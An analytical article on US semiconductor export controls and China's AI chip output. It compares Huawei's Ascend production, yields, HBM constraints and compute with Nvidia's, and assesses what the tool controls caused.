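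The total fits fairly well with Huawei's forecast of about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026. At early 2026 prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table would bring in about that much (84 billion yuan). That would leave no revenue from the 950DT, but Huawei planned to release that chip only in the last quarter.

The 950DT figures are the least certain. Only a seventh of the computing power in the table depends on Chinese HBM, and even that share may be an overestimate. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. TrendForce reported third-hand that CXMT had started small-scale production of HBM3E, a fairly recent type. Epoch AI derived its smuggling estimate from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

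The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but their combined computing power grows by only about half, from roughly 580,000 H100s on Patel and colleagues' figures. The reason is that an Ascend 950 has less processing power than a 910C. Huawei shrank the two dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each, probably to improve yield. If defects fall at random on the wafer:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

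A process that yields 40% at 665 mm² would yield about 58% at 400 mm². A wafer also holds about 143 of the smaller dies, so it would give 41 chips instead of 16. Each chip is weaker, but the wafer would still deliver about 60% more computing power. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, so the real yield may be quite different.

Even at a yield of 20%, wafers would not be the main constraint. SMIC would then need about 6,200 wafers a month to make all the 950s in the table, less than a third of the lower estimate of its advanced capacity.

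### Has the gap widened?

McGuire says Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025. The newest node China could produce without serious limits on quantity was five generations behind. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. It expects that ratio to hold until 2030, so the gap in density may have stopped growing.

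The gap between individual chips depends on what one compares. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as the Chinese 910C. McGuire put the gap at about five times in late 2025, and the newer Epoch AI analysis puts it at nearly seven times in 2026. Both project a gap of about 17 times by the end of 2027. Part of the increase comes from Nvidia's chips being especially fast at calculations with very short, four-bit numbers, which not every AI task can use.

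Huawei's older AI chips relied on TSMC, which made the first Ascend 910 and many or all of the dies in the 910C. When Huawei had to rely on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, its next chip had less processing power than the one before. Performance and silicon area fell by about the same proportion, which suggests that the drop came from manufacturing limits rather than poor design.

Huawei is catching up with Nvidia in number of chips. It made about 18% as many as Nvidia sold in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 25% in 2026. But Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 have the computing power of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's computing power is under 4% of Nvidia's. In McGuire's high scenario for Huawei, that share falls from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

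Neither Huawei's nor Nvidia's total equals its country's AI compute. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestically produced AI compute, and its rival Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, and its total leaves out American chips from Google and others. Including these other chipmakers would not change the conclusion that the United States has far more AI compute.

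Epoch AI also compared the speed of the chips' memory, which often matters more than processing power when a model is answering users. By that measure, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. In processing power, it would stay around 1%.

### Evidence that the controls have failed

The stated aim of the October 2022 rules was to stop China from making any advanced chips, including 14 nm ones. By that standard they failed, since SMIC makes 7 nm chips in volume without EUV and plans to make many more. If Huali succeeds in its work on a second 7 nm line, that would show the know-how has spread beyond one company. A small second producer would add few AI chips while memory is scarce, but it would make China's supply less vulnerable to restrictions on SMIC.

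Huawei can also link weak chips into large systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. Each 910C has a third of the computing power of an Nvidia B200, so Huawei's system equals 128 B200s and is more powerful than Nvidia's rack. A larger Huawei system with 8,192 chips was due at the end of 2026.

Such systems use the available chips better but do not add to their number. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would fill only about 130 of the largest systems. The links between distant chips also get congested, so the software has to keep most communication between nearby chips. Huawei's software is still much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers available to help, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026,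 runs well on Ascend, but running a finished model is easier than training one.

The critics' best evidence is the quality of Chinese AI models. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said these models were only three to six months behind American ones. The White House estimated that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

A short lag in models is compatible with a large gap in compute. McGuire says the computing power for a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If models improved only through more computing power, a lag of three to six months would mean that Chinese developers trained with:

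4.2^(3/12) to 4.2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4 to 2 times less

Huawei's total output is about 1/25 of Nvidia's, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. They use foreign chips, and they can also concentrate their chips on a few training runs, use more efficient methods and learn from published research.

Model rankings are therefore weak evidence of whether tool controls work. A compute shortage may show up first in how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper from December 2025.

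### Imports, smuggling and rented computing

Legal imports could increase China's AI compute faster than any new plant. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The companies had asked for 3.4 million. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but faster memory, so the approved chips would have roughly matched Huawei's 2026 output in processing power.

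Few H200s seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*), and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there. McGuire calculated that receiving 3 million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in any single year until at least 2028.

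Estimates of smuggling usually run to tens of thousands of chips, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). It equates the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC to about 1 million H100s, so this one enforcement failure amounted to far more than the smuggling known at the time. These smuggling estimates date from May 2025, and the Nvidia scandal of November 2026 has since raised new questions about how many chips are smuggled.

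Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad. A BIS rule due to take effect on 19 November 2026 will restrict this, according to National Law Review (2026). Suppliers will need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS decides case by case.

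Rented chips give Chinese developers compute without adding to China's own stock, and a foreign government can cut off access to them. With rented chips and other sources, Chinese companies can use more compute than domestic chip production provides. Tool controls affect only that production.

### What tool controls caused

Several policies have influenced these numbers at the same time, sometimes in opposite directions.

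| Policy | Effect on the AI chips China makes | Effect on the compute China has |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. ban on selling AI chips | Raises it, by giving Huawei customers | Lowers it |
| Ban on foreign plants making Huawei's chips | Moves production to SMIC | Lowers it |
| Ban on HBM exports | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Tool controls | Lower it | Lower it |
| Chinese subsidies | Raise it | Raise it |

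Huawei's rising sales are weak evidence against tool controls, because Huawei would probably have sold fewer chips if its customers could have bought Nvidia's freely. Huawei's AI chip revenue was forecast to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia says its own share of the Chinese market fell to zero.

CSET judges that export controls almost certainly slowed Huawei, which needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend chip and have it made in China. The delay began when Huawei lost access to TSMC under a restriction that was not a tool control. Tool controls affected how well SMIC could replace TSMC.

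Epoch AI's 25-fold gap for 2026 consists of about four times as many Nvidia chips, each nearly seven times as powerful. The performance gap breaks down roughly as follows:

- The B300 has about twice as much processor silicon, since it uses two dies of nearly the largest size that a lithography machine can print.
- TSMC's denser process gives Nvidia at most another factor of two. The true figure for the B300 is lower, because Nvidia makes it on an older process than its next chips.
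- At least a further factor of 1.6 comes from chip design, clock speed, power and similar differences.

Tool controls are the main reason for the difference in density, and they explain some of the difference in silicon area, because poor yields make large dies expensive. They have little to do with the rest. By this rough estimate, they account for at most a factor of about four in the performance of each chip.

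The gap in numbers is mainly due to memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. That is optimistic, since at 40% yield it would take 26,000 wafers a month, which exceeds the lower estimate of SMIC's total advanced capacity. But Beijing also seems to see memory as the bottleneck, since in the 2025 trade talks it asked Washington to relax the limits on HBM and not those on lithography machines.

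The HBM shortage comes mostly from the export ban on the memory itself and high demand worldwide. Tool controls make it harder for China to replace the lost supply. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* predicts that a lack of advanced equipment will keep holding back Chinese HBM. However, CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy Japanese machines to make the vertical connections, so the equipment rules have been less strict for memory than for SMIC's most advanced plants. CXMT is also new to HBM and would have needed time to learn even without the controls.

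Stricter controls on logic tools would thus have barely reduced the number of Ascend chips made in 2026, because SMIC could already make more processors than Huawei had memory for. Their effect should grow as CXMT expands its memory production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get domestically in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's processing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. If Huawei tried to close that gap by adding more processor dies to each chip, it would need many more wafers from SMIC, and the supply of logic tools would again limit output.

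A slower Nvidia or a faster CXMT would change these forecasts, but probably not the overall picture before 2030. In an optimistic case where China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s that year. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

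Huawei hopes to get around the limit on density after 2030 by stacking layers of processor circuits. The machines that align and bond the layers are mostly free of export controls, and Chinese demand for them is rising. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Stacking two large AI dies is much harder than stacking the small phone chips Huawei is practising on, because large dies have more defects and produce more heat. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser chips two years earlier. But if Huawei succeeds, controls that focus on lithography will restrict its chips less than they do now.
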